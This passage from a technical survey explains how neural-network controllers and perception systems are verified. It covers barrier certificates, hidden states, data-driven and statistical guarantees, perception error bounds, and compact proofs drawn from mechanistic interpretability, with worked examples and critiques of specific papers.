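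B can itself be a neural network. Developers usually train a candidate, check it with a verifier and train it again if it fails. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) computes the training loss over whole sets of states instead of single points, so a loss of zero already proves that all the conditions hold.

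Sometimes engineers have already proved that a range of actions is safe. In adaptive cruise control, for example, a car may always brake as hard as it can, and may do something else only if it has enough distance left. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) reuse such proofs in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They only have to show that the network always picks an action from the safe range, and the existing proof then shows that the system stays safe for unlimited time.

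Teuber and colleagues applied this to eight networks that advise pilots on avoiding a collision, each with 270 ReLU units. The previous advice determines which network is used. They proved that, when the other aircraft is in level flight, two networks never give advice that leads to a near collision, excluding the message that there is no conflict. The other six sometimes do, and the tool found between about 5,000 and 49,000 regions of counterexamples for each. In one case, the pilot is following advice to climb when the network advises descending, and a near collision follows six seconds later. They also trained an airship controller that performed very well in tests but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because it couldn't cope with some unlikely gusts of wind.

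### When part of the state is hidden

All of these proofs use a complete system model, and the controllers receive the true state. To see what changes when a verifier can't read the state, take a system with two variables and no controller:

x₁ → 0.5x₁ and x₂ → 1.1x₂

The system is unsafe when x₂ exceeds 1. The verifier knows both rules but not the starting values. If it measures only x₁, it will never detect the danger, because x₂ has no effect on x₁. The readings are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 whether x₂ starts at 0 and stays there or starts at 0.9 and exceeds 1 two steps later.

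Now suppose the sensor measures the sum y = x₁ + x₂ instead, and the first two readings are 0.7 and 0.53. This gives two equations:

x₁ + x₂ = 0.7

0.5x₁ + 1.1x₂ = 0.53

Subtracting half of the first reading from the second leaves 0.6x₂ = 0.18, so x₂ started at 0.3 and x₁ at 0.4. Since 0.3 × 1.1¹² is about 0.94 and 0.3 × 1.1¹³ is about 1.04, x₂ will cross 1 at step 13. At the second reading, the verifier can therefore predict the crossing twelve steps ahead, even though it has never measured x₂ on its own.

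A system is observable if its outputs over time determine its starting state. For a linear system with n variables, each of the first n readings gives one equation, and the system is observable if these equations have exactly one solution. They do when y = x₁ + x₂, but not when y = x₁, because the second equation is then half of the first and adds no information. If a controller also acts on a linear system, a verifier that knows the controller's actions can subtract their effect.

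Real sensors have errors. If each reading may be off by 0.01, then 0.6x₂ may be off by 0.015 and x₂ by 0.025. The starting value is therefore between 0.275 and 0.325, and the crossing comes between steps 12 and 14. A later reading narrows this range a lot, because x₂ has grown by then while x₁ has almost vanished. If the reading at step 5 is 0.496, combining it with the first reading puts the starting value between 0.293 and 0.307, so the crossing must come at step 13.

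Observability alone doesn't ensure a useful estimate. If x₁ grew by a factor of 1.09 instead of halving, the system would still be observable, but the two variables would behave almost identically. The same sensor error of 0.01 would then allow an error of about 2.1 in x₂, which is twice the safety limit.

Conversely, a verifier can sometimes prove safety without observing a variable. If x₂ shrank by a tenth at each step and started below 1, it would stay below 1 whatever the sensor measured. The verifier can prove safety if the model, the possible starting states and the readings together rule out every unsafe state.

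A controller that acts on readings faces the same problem. In the example, a safe controller would have to act as if x₂ had started at 0.325. Engineers give the controller an observer, a program that estimates the state from the outputs. As *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) points out, most certified controllers assume access to the true state, so an observer must come with an error bound that the controller's certificate can tolerate. The paper trains an observer together with a certificate of the observer's robustness. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses conformal prediction to obtain safety guarantees from noisy outputs, with obstacle avoidance as its example.

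In security, the goal may be to keep the state hidden. *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses barrier certificates to bound the probability that a system has a given "observational property", which concerns what an outsider can infer from the system's outputs. For example, a sensor that measures only x₁ would suit an owner who wants to keep x₂ secret, even though it would be a bad choice for a safety inspector.

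### Inferring hidden states and dynamics together

So far, the verifier has known the system's rules. If it doesn't, even perfect readings may not be enough for a proof. Suppose the sensor measures y = x₁ + c·x₂ with an unknown c. Starting at x₂ = 0.3 with c = 1 gives the same readings forever as starting at x₂ = 0.6 with c = 0.5. But x₂ crosses 1 at step 13 in the first case and at step 6 in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the verifier needs some prior knowledge of the scale of the hidden variable x₂.

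Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, supply this knowledge as a probability distribution. They assume that the next state is a polynomial function of the current one, with a known form but unknown coefficients. The verifier sees only noisy outputs. The method has four stages:

1. **Prior.** The verifier states how plausible each combination of coefficients and starting state is before it sees any data.
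2. **Sampling.** A program proposes coefficients and a starting state, simulates the system and calculates how likely the actual readings would be. It then compares the proposal with the last one it accepted. If the new one is more plausible, the program accepts it, and if it is a tenth as plausible, the program accepts it 10% of the time. In the long run, the accepted proposals follow the posterior, which is the prior updated by the data.
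3. **Certificate.** The verifier looks for one function h that works as a barrier for several hundred sampled systems at once.
4. **Validation.** The verifier draws new systems from the posterior and checks h on each. A single failure is enough to reject it.

The function h has the opposite sign to B, so it is positive inside the set that the system must not leave. The condition for each step is

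h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

with γ between 0 and 1. As the system approaches the edge, h may shrink towards 0, but it can't become negative. The condition has to hold at every point of a region, not just at sampled points. Since both h and the dynamics are polynomials, the verifier can prove it by writing the difference between the two sides as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. For instance, x² − 2x + 2 is always positive because it equals (x − 1)² + 1. A further term restricts the condition to the region of interest. Standard optimisation software finds the coefficients of h and the squares together, though it may miss a barrier that exists.

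If h passes validation, the theorem can show with 99.9% confidence that the probability that the real system can never leave the set is at least 95%. This requires 232 validation systems, although the clean-sample argument from the third section would need only 135. The remaining 5% expresses the verifier's uncertainty about which system it is dealing with. It is not the fraction of runs in which the system leaves the set, because the set either holds the real system forever or it doesn't.

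This probability is meaningful only if the prior is right, because the proof treats the real system as a random draw from the prior. The proof doesn't cover a verifier whose prior practically excludes the true coefficients. It also assumes that the sampled systems are independent, but the sampling program generates each sample from the previous one, so neighbouring samples are similar. To reduce this dependence, Lefringhausen and colleagues discarded 150 samples between every two they kept, and they describe the remaining samples as approximately independent.

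They tested the method on the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, a simplified nerve cell with two variables:

x₁ → x₁ + 0.1(x₁ − x₂ − x₁³)

x₂ → x₂ + 0.1(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃)

The verifier received the first rule and 2,000 noisy readings of x₁, but not the three θ values. The first rule fixes the scale of x₂, which avoids the ambiguity described above. The set had to contain a disc of radius 1 and fit inside a disc of radius 3. In each of 50 repetitions with new readings, the software found a candidate using 696 sampled systems. Validation rejected 14 candidates and accepted 36, all of which were valid for the true system. When the researchers drew the systems from the prior instead of the posterior, the software never found a candidate, because the systems differed too much for one function to fit them all.

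This is a good result from readings of one variable, but all 50 runs used the same true θ values and a prior centred close to them, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the prior is wrong. The certificate also applies only if the system is already in the set, and a user who can't see the state has to establish that separately. The method has no controller in the loop, and Lefringhausen and colleagues leave controllers that act on outputs to future work.

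### Unknown dynamics with every variable in view

The problem is much easier if the verifier can measure the whole state and knows that the system is linear. In the simplest case, the next state is ax + bu, where x is the current state and u is the controller's action. One experiment with x = 1 and u = 0 gives a, and another with x = 0 and u = 1 gives b.

*Model-Free Verification for Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a neural controller with known weights. The verifier records states, actions and next states without noise, and the experiments must be varied enough to separate the effects of all the variables. A car with four state variables and one action needs at least five records. With fewer, the calculation has no solution, and further records barely change the answer. The method is "model-free" because it uses the records directly in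 the proof. But records this good also determine the model exactly, so the verifier is at no disadvantage from not knowing the dynamics at the start.

The network is then the harder part. Wang and colleagues enclose each activation function between straight lines and use sums of squares to bound where the car can go. The car started within 0.1 of the lane's centre and had to stay within 2 of it. The bound was 5% of the permitted distance after one step, at most 57% after two and 122% after three, so they proved safety only for the first two steps. The car probably doesn't drift like this, because a separate calculation, which holds for all time, proved that it returns to the centre from a whole region of starting states. The paper also gives an invariance test, which checks whether every state in a set stays in the set after one step. Errors don't accumulate because the test covers only a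 single step.

They also certified a neural controller that balances a pendulum, using five records from very close to the upright position. A pendulum is only approximately linear there, so the records don't exactly meet the theorem's assumptions, and the proof strictly applies only to a linear approximation of the pendulum.

Disturbances make exact recovery impossible. If a one-variable system goes from 1 to 0.98 and a disturbance may have moved it by up to 0.05, the multiplier is between 0.93 and 1.03, so the system could shrink towards 0 or grow without limit. Oumer and colleagues therefore look for a barrier certificate that works for every linear model consistent with the records. They describe these models by a matrix zonotope, a zonotope whose centre and other terms are matrices. If the disturbance stays within its known bound, this set is guaranteed to contain the true model. The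 result is then certain and holds for all time and for any controller, neural or not, whose actions stay in the permitted range.

The direct search for such a certificate treats every unknown entry of the model as an additional variable. With one input, this gives 11 variables for a system with two state variables and 41 for one with five. The search worked for two state variables but needed too much memory for more. Oumer and colleagues then used only the central model and treated all deviations from it as an extra disturbance. This reduces the 41 variables to 11, and they report a certificate for a system with five state variables.

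The published figures for that example contradict the claim. The enlarged disturbance can move each variable by up to 2.17 in a single step. The central model takes the initial state (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) to about (1.2, 1.7, 1.4, 1.3, 1.4). The unsafe region includes (1.6, 0.3, 0.3, 2.6, 0.3), which differs from that point by at most 1.4 in any variable. The system in the calculation can therefore go from an initial state to an unsafe one in one step, so no function can meet all three conditions. Either a published figure is wrong or the software accepted an invalid certificate. The theorem is unaffected, but the example doesn't show that the less computationally demanding search works with five variables.

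For nonlinear systems, the verifier needs another way to rule out unexpected behavior between the recorded states. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes methods that combine a grid of samples with known Lipschitz constants to give guarantees that hold with certainty. Like the grids of queries in the fourth section, these grids are practical only for a few variables. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) uses a single recorded trajectory of a partly unknown system in place of a model, and a solver then checks the certificate. Its certificates relax the condition on each step by considering several consecutive steps together.

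### When the recorded data mislead

Recordings of a person's actions can misstate how well an action works if the person could see something that the sensors missed. Suppose a road is dry half the time and icy half the time, and light braking stops a car in time on 95% of dry occasions but only 20% of icy ones. Human drivers can see the ice, so they brake lightly on 90% of dry occasions and only 10% of icy ones. In their data, light braking works 87.5% of the time. A controller that can't see the ice and always brakes lightly would succeed only 57.5% of the time, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct the overestimate.

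*Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) shows how to keep a system's chance of staying safe above a set level without recovering the hidden variable or the full dynamics. The method uses Q, the probability of staying safe until the end of an episode, given the visible state, the time left and the next action, if a fixed reference policy takes over afterwards. At each step, the controller may choose only an action whose Q is at least the average Q of the reference policy's actions. Such an action always exists, because the best action can't be worse than the average. For example, if the reference policy starts with more than an 80% chance of a safe episode, the controller keeps the chance at 80% or more.

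The hard part is estimating Q without bias from misleading data. Methods from causal inference can do this if the data include a suitable extra variable, such as one through which the action has its whole effect. Jing and Nakahira also assume that the hidden variable depends only on the current visible state. This assumption fails for ice, since a road that was icy a second ago is probably still icy.

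They simulated a car that had to obey changing speed limits for ten steps on a road of varying slipperiness. Their controller met the 80% target, while a standard barrier method that used the recorded data without correction missed it. However, they gave their controller an unbiased estimate of Q, so the simulation tested the safety rule but not the harder task of learning Q from the data.

### Certificates for a single step

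*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assumes much less about the dynamics. Both the dynamics and the disturbances are unknown, but the verifier observes the full state before and after each of many random steps. Wu and colleagues write that a guarantee for longer periods generally cannot be obtained without information such as a Lipschitz constant, so they certify only the next step. With confidence 1 − δ, for at least a share 1 − α₁ of the states in the safe set, a system starting there has a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of still being in the set one step later.

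Their most economical method for single recorded steps fits a barrier function with m adjustable coefficients and needs

N ≥ (2/(α₁α₂)) × (ln(1/δ) + m + 1)

samples. With α₁ = α₂ = 5%, 99.9% confidence and nine coefficients, that is about 13,500. A version for more general functions needs about 210,000.

This guarantee does not need the barrier function, because the test only checks whether any sampled step left the safe set. The function must be negative outside the safe set but may be 0 everywhere inside it. A function that is 0 everywhere inside passes whenever all the sampled steps end in the safe set, and no function passes if one of them ends outside. By the clean-sample bound, about 2,760 samples without an exit show that at most 0.25% of random steps leave the set, so at most 5% of states can have more than a 5% chance of leaving. Another of the paper's methods makes better use of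 the function by giving each state its own bound on the probability of leaving.

Wu and colleagues suggest reapplying the guarantee at every step while the system runs. This is risky because the guarantee is about states spread evenly over the safe set, and a running system may concentrate in the states that are about to leave it. For example, if x₂ is multiplied by 1.1 at each step and values from 0 to 1 are safe, only safe states above about 0.909 leave at the next step. At least 90% of safe states are therefore still safe one step later, but every state except 0 eventually leaves the safe set.

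The five methods for unknown dynamics compare as follows:

| Method | What the verifier measures | Main assumptions | Result | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefringhausen and colleagues | noisy outputs | polynomial dynamics of known form, correct prior, independent samples | probabilistic | all time |
| Wang and colleagues | exact states and actions; it also has the controller's weights | linear system | certain | a few steps, or all time |
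| Oumer and colleagues | states and actions | linear system, disturbance within a known bound | certain | all time |
| Jing and Nakahira | visible variables and actions | hidden variable independent of the past given the visible state, unbiased Q | probabilistic | one episode |
| Wu and colleagues | full state before and after each step | independent samples from a stated distribution | probabilistic | one step |

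The two results that hold with certainty both assume linearity, which a finite set of records can refute but never confirm. An engineer may have good physical reasons to believe it for a car at steady speed, but not for a car that is skidding. If the assumption is false, the calculation may still produce a certificate, with no sign of the problem.

None of the five methods verifies a neural controller that acts on noisy outputs from a system with unknown dynamics, although many real robots are like this. The 2026 survey mentions a method by Jahanshahi and Zamani that designs a safe controller for an unknown, partly observable system. That may help an engineer who can choose the controller, but not one who has to verify a network that has already been trained.

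## Can proofs and statistics be combined when only part of a system can be modelled?

Often only one part of a system lacks a model. The maker of a car that steers by camera has the steering program and good equations for how the car moves, but no equation for the images the camera will record, which depend on shadows, rain, dirt on the lens and other factors that nobody can fully list. A verifier can use data to bound the errors of the network that interprets the images, then prove that the rest of the system is safe for every error within that bound.

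Suppose x is the car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, negative to the left. The network estimates it as x + v, where v is the error, and at each step the controller corrects half of the estimated distance. The next position is

x − 0.5(x + v) = 0.5x − 0.5v

If the car starts within 0.4 m of the centre and no error exceeds 0.4 m, the next position is at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 m from the centre, and so is every later one. This proof doesn't involve the network's weights or any images, so it works for a network of any size. But it doesn't show that the errors stay within 0.4 m. To find out, the verifier has to drive the car many times with a more accurate instrument on board and record the errors.

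### Adding up the chances of failure

Suppose the error exceeds 0.4 m with a probability of 0.1% at each step, and a run lasts 20 steps. The chance of at least one such error is at most 20 × 0.1% = 2%, so the car stays within 0.4 m for the whole run with a probability of at least 98%. Statisticians call this addition the union bound, and it holds whether or not the failures are independent:

- If they are independent, the probability of a run without any is 0.999²⁰, or 98.02%.
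- If they always come together, for example because of dirt on the lens, it is 99.9%.
- If a run can contain at most one, it is exactly 98%, the worst case.

The true chance of staying safe may be higher, because an excessive error doesn't always cause an accident. For instance, an error of 0.5 m would take the car at most 0.45 m from the centre.

The proof about positions holds for all time, but the statistical guarantee weakens as runs get longer. The same sum gives a guarantee of 80% for 200 steps and no guarantee for 1,000 steps.

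Bounding such a small rate also takes a lot of data. With conformal prediction, which uses one of the highest errors in a sample as the limit, a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 runs. Recording only the largest error in each run takes less data. Separate runs are independent even though errors within a run may not be, so 49 runs are enough to bound the largest error of a new run with 98% probability. However, the worst moment of a run then sets the limit for all its other moments.

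### Error bounds that depend on the state

A single limit on the network's error makes the proof weaker than necessary if the network is inaccurate only in certain places. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 m when the car is within 0.5 m of the centre, but up to 0.6 m further out. With one limit of 0.6 m, the verifier can prove only that a car starting within 0.5 m of the centre stays within 0.6 m. With a separate limit for each region, it can prove that the car is within 0.3 m of the centre after one step and 0.2 m after two, so the car never reaches the region with larger errors.

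Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, turned this idea into a method. The same team extended it later that year (Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*). For a guarantee of 95%, it works like this:

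1. Record complete runs under the controller that is to be verified, with the true states and the network's estimates.
2. Use some of the runs to divide the state space into M box-shaped regions.
3. For each of the other runs, note the largest error that occurred in each region.
4. Set a limit for each region that a new run will exceed with a probability of at most 5%/M.
5. Compute the reachable sets as if the error could take any value up to the limit for the current region.

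By the union bound, a new run breaks at least one of the limits with a probability of at most 5%, and a run that breaks none stays inside the reachable sets at every step. The bound adds failure probabilities over regions rather than time steps, because step 3 already takes the worst moment of each run. With seven regions, each gets a failure probability of 0.71%, and if 1,500 runs pass through a region, its limit is the tenth-largest error. Dividing the 5% among 90 time steps would leave 0.056% for each, and 1,500 runs would be too few to set a limit.

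A genetic algorithm chooses the regions. It starts with random divisions of the state space, keeps the better half, and combines and alters these to make new ones. A division scores well if its limits are low in regions that runs visit often and at early steps, since early errors have the most time to grow. The runs used to choose the regions must be separate from those used to set the limits, as with any specification chosen after seeing the data.

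Both papers use Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to roll back up one hill to gain enough speed for the other. A network estimates the car's position from an image of 400 by 600 pixels, and a second, much smaller network controls the thrust. The controller receives the true speed, because a single image doesn't show it. Waite and colleagues recorded 4,000 runs, using 500 to choose regions, 1,500 to set limits and 2,000 for testing. These were the results over 90 steps:

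| Error limits | Largest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One limit everywhere | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| One for each time step (an earlier method) | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

The track is 1.8 units long, so with one limit the largest set covers more than half of it. Seven optimised regions make that set about eight times smaller. The position of the boundaries matters as well as their number. Five equal regions gave 0.520, much worse than the 0.230 for four. The extra computing time comes from reachable sets that overlap two regions, because they split into branches that the verifier has to follow separately.

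The sizes in the table are for starting positions between −0.51 and −0.49, a fifth of the range in the recorded runs. The 95% guarantee applies to the full range, for which Waite and colleagues also computed the sets using their best method. For the narrow range alone, the same limits guarantee only 75%, because the permitted failures might all start there.

The advantage over setting limits for each time step is smaller than it appears in the table. When Geng and colleagues gave that method more runs for tuning, its largest set shrank from 0.225 to 0.177. They also allowed the 5% to be split unevenly between regions, which made little difference with seven regions. With an even split, 95.2% of the test runs stayed within the limits, close to the target.

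Their second case study is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using 21 laser distance readings. The two methods performed almost equally. With nine regions, the reachable sets had a total area of 2.456 m² and the guaranteed distance from the walls was 20.95 cm. With limits for each time step, the area was 2.469 m² and the distance was 19.82 cm. Most branches came from the controller, which always steers fully left or fully right, so the verifier must follow both possibilities whenever the estimate could call for either. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches into a larger set that contains them all, which keeps the result valid but makes it looser. With at most 25 branches per step, the calculation took 49 hours and proved a distance of 9 cm. With at most 100, it took 109 hours and proved 21 cm, and allowing more did not increase the distance.

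### How wrong may the perception be?

The verifier can also work in the opposite direction and calculate which errors the rest of the system can tolerate. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

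The analysis divided the aircraft's position into left, centre and right, and its heading into straight, turned left and turned right. It then allowed the network's estimates to take any value, found every sequence of estimates that leads to an unsafe state, and excluded those sequences. The remaining sequences define the weakest assumption about the perception system that guarantees the modelled aircraft stays safe. A system that violates this assumption can make the aircraft unsafe.

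The assumption permits many wrong estimates. For example, if the aircraft is on the right and turned to the right, the only safe command is to turn left. The controller gives this command whether the network estimates the state correctly or wrongly places the aircraft in the centre, turned right. Training could therefore focus on the errors that lead to unsafe commands.

Nobody can prove that the camera and TaxiNet always meet the assumption, because that would again require a model of all possible images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore use the assumption as a monitor that checks each estimate during operation and aborts if the sequence is no longer safe. The monitor doesn't need the aircraft's true position, because in their model the starting position is known and each command has only one possible result, so the commands determine where the aircraft is. But a gust of wind that pushed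 a real aircraft off course would make the monitor's record of its position wrong.

The safety guarantee doesn't depend on how often the network errs, so bad weather makes the monitor abort more often but can't invalidate the guarantee. Calculations using error rates from 11,108 images show that the probability of an abort approaches 100% as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The method therefore doesn't prove that the aircraft will complete its journey. It also assumes that aborting is safe, which is reasonable for an aircraft on a taxiway but not for one about to land.

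A monitor can also check activations inside the network. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) analysed only the last layers of a driving network developed by Audi. They assumed that the activations entering these layers stay within the range seen in training, and a monitor raises a warning if they don't. Under this assumption, they proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right, but they could not prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead there. A second network detects right-hand bends in the images, so the proof doesn't cover bends that this second network misses.

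### Replacing the camera with an image generator

The taxiway benchmark in the second section replaces the camera with a network that generates images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained this generator on 10,000 images of a runway from a flight simulator. It takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two inputs that account for other variation, such as which part of the dashed centre line is in view. Connecting the generator to the network that reads the images gives a single network that ordinary white-box methods can handle, with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

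They divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each. This proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a small enough heading error stays on the runway and gets close to its centre within 16 seconds. Unlike the error limits above, the result involves no failure probability, but it covers only images that the generator can produce.

No one has proved that the generator can produce every image the camera might record. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. This check exposed an alternative generator that left out large parts of the centre line. But the proof doesn't cover a training image that is merely close to a generated one, because the controller may respond differently to it. The generator also produced flawed images near the ends of the range of its two extra inputs, so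 they limited both to 80% of that range, which excludes 36% of the possible combinations from the proof. They left other weather and times of day for later work.

### When conditions change

An error limit based on sunny days may not hold in fog. The proof that the car stays within 0.4 m if all errors are below 0.4 m is still correct, but it no longer applies when errors exceed that limit. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that TaxiNet classified the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

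The data used to set the limits has to match real use, but the network's training data does not. In the Mountain Car study, the perception network was trained without blurred images, but all the recorded runs used them, so the limits took the resulting errors into account. The test runs were blurred in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if the blur appears only after the limits are set.

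Mixing conditions in the data helps only partly, because the resulting guarantee can be much weaker for a single condition. If a tenth of the recorded runs took place in fog, a 95% guarantee for the mixture allows half of the foggy runs to fail. Watson and colleagues therefore model the network's errors separately for each condition and derive a bound on the chance of failure that holds for any order of conditions. An expert has to list the conditions in advance and supply images for each. The bound also assumes that the observed error frequencies are exact, and *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises this line of work for not accounting for the limited sample size. An error that never occurs in 100 images could still have a probability of 3%.

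Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, test whether an old model of the errors still applies in a new environment. They divide the states into cells and estimate a range for the probability of each size of error in each cell. A program then calculates the highest chance of failure these ranges allow. With new data, they calculate how likely it is that the new probabilities lie within the old ranges. The result is a two-part guarantee, such as "with 95% confidence, at least 98% of runs are safe". Multiplying the two figures gives an overall probability of at least 93%.

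For this to work, the 95% must apply to all the cells together. If each of 100 cells independently has a 99% chance of being within its range, the chance that all of them are is 37%. But Peper and colleagues use the median confidence of the cells, because cells with little data would make the lowest value uninformative. The median can show that an environment has changed, but it can't support a guarantee for the whole system, since up to half the cells may have lower confidence.

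The statistics can also fail on a clear day if the car starts to visit different states. Suppose engineers replace the controller in the lane example with one that cuts corners and often drives 0.8 m from the centre. The network's errors there reach 0.6 m, but the old runs contain almost no data from there. Geng and colleagues give any region without data the lowest limit among its neighbours. This does little harm if the car almost never enters the region, but a new controller may take it there often. Both of the team's papers therefore require that the recorded runs use the same controller as the final system. Waite and colleagues leave other controllers, and the step from simulation to a real vehicle, to future work.

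Even with the same controller, a verifier can underestimate the errors by measuring them on separate photographs instead of complete runs. One large error pushes the car towards the edge of the lane, where the next image is likely to cause another large error. This effect appears in complete runs but not in photographs taken along the centre of the lane.

A monitor could warn the driver when the limits no longer hold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes deriving such monitors from the properties that engineers have verified. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) states the conditions in terms of a network's internal representations, for systems that don't estimate positions. Checking the error limit is harder, because the monitor would need the car's true position. A second, more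 accurate sensor could provide it, but the car could then use that sensor to steer instead.

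## How much does access to the internals add to a guarantee?

A verifier can also combine proof and testing on a single network, using proof for some inputs and tests for the rest. On the spike network, interval arithmetic shows that g is 0 for every x up to 0.7, and linear bounds show the same from 0.75 to 1. Only the inputs between 0.7 and 0.75 still need testing. Since 1% of them break the 0.5 limit, about 300 random tests there will find a violation with 95% probability. A verifier without the weights has to test the whole range and needs 5,990 tests to reach the same probability.

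### Verified regions and error rates

Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, try to build such partial proofs into a standard statistical bound. With m random test inputs, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

For 100 test inputs, 5 errors and a 5% chance that the bound fails (δ), the margin is 12.2 percentage points, which bounds the true error rate at 17.2%. If a verifier has also proved that the network makes no errors in a region containing a share p of the inputs it will receive in use, Walker and Lomuscio calculate that the same bound fails less often. With p = 4.5%, the chance of failure falls from 5% to 4.5%, and with p = 21% it halves. If the verifier instead keeps δ at 5%, the margin for p = 21% shrinks from 12.2 to 11.1 points according to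 their formula, about as much as it would with 21 extra test inputs.

These gains are doubtful, because a verified region doesn't change how many errors turn up in an ordinary random test. If the true error rate is 10%, each test input fails with probability 10%, even if a proof rules out failures in part of the input space. The derivation treats test inputs from the verified region as adding nothing to the gap between the true and observed error rates, but each of them pulls the observed rate down. The tighter bound still holds at the settings above because the standard formula is so cautious, but it can fail at stricter ones. For example, suppose a network is right on a verified half of the inputs and wrong on all the others. With 10,000 test inputs and a permitted failure chance of one in a million, the tighter bound gives a margin of 2.1 points, but the observed error rate falls below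 the true 50% by more than that margin about nine times in a million.

Verification does help if it is used to choose where to test. A verifier can draw all its test inputs from outside the verified region and multiply the resulting limit on the error rate by 1 − p. With p = 21%, 100 clean tests then limit the overall error rate to about 2.3% instead of 3%. But a large p can be hard to get. Walker and Lomuscio don't verify a network and take p as known, though they show how to estimate it from a separate sample. For a network with a handful of inputs, such as the aircraft collision networks, a verifier might well cover a large share of the inputs. For photographs, p is probably close to zero, because a new photograph almost never falls into the tiny neighbourhoods that verifiers can cover.

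### Rules read from activations

Patterns inside the network can define larger and more natural regions. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that runs a network on many inputs, records which units in a chosen layer are on, and trains a decision tree to predict the output from them. Each path through the tree becomes a rule, such as "if units 3 and 7 are on and unit 12 is off, the label is 2". A solver with access to the network's weights then tries to prove each rule.

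In the spike network, a solver with access to the weights can find a violation that all 1,001 evenly spaced queries miss. Only one of those queries, x = 0.701, has the first two units on and the third off, and the output there is 0. The recorded data therefore support the rule "if the first two units are on and the third is off, the output is below 0.5", which gives the solver a specific activation pattern to check. The solver would refute the rule, because x = 0.7006 has the same pattern and an output of 0.8.

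Prophecy's own check would miss it too, because it covers only the inputs that fit the pattern and lie inside a box around the recorded examples. Here the box is the single point 0.701, where the rule is true. When a proof fails on a larger box, the tool shrinks the box, if necessary to one recorded example, so it always proves the rule for at least one input.

On a network that reads handwritten digits, the solver proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule concerns a layer with ten units, which appear to be the final scores for the ten digits. Its condition requires a score above 2,202.6 for 5 and caps every other digit's score below that, except for 9, so it already contains most of the conclusion. A rule for the digit 2 used an earlier layer with 32 units and was a more serious test. The solver ruled out six of the nine other digits in 20 minutes and ran out of time on the remaining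 three.

A rule without a proof is still a statistical observation. The rule for 2 was right on 94.7% of the new images that fitted it, and an engineer could use it to flag doubtful cases during operation. Such rules become less reliable for larger networks. Gopinath and colleagues extracted rules from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to predict when it would tell cars from trucks correctly. The rule for correct answers was right every time on the training images but only 67% of the time on new ones. They offer no proofs for CLIP.

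### Shorter proofs through understanding

If someone has worked out how a network computes its answers, a proof can follow the same steps and skip many cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on 151 tiny transformers, each trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single attention layer, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one and then copies the number with the most weight.

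The property here is a lower limit on accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences. Running the network on every one of them gives the exact answer and doesn't require the weights. A shorter proof uses a mathematical fact about networks of this kind: if the network is right on certain simplified versions of a sequence, with at most three different numbers in each, it is right on the sequence itself. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and allow for the worst possible error. These are the averages over the 151 networks:

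| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the simplified sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without one error-reducing trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The best argument for this approach is that the second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, while its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. But a guarantee of 95.3% does not rule out failure on nearly one sequence in twenty, and for a safety property, whether such failures occur may be the only question that matters. Testing 10,000 random sequences would support a figure of about 98.7%, though only with 95% confidence.

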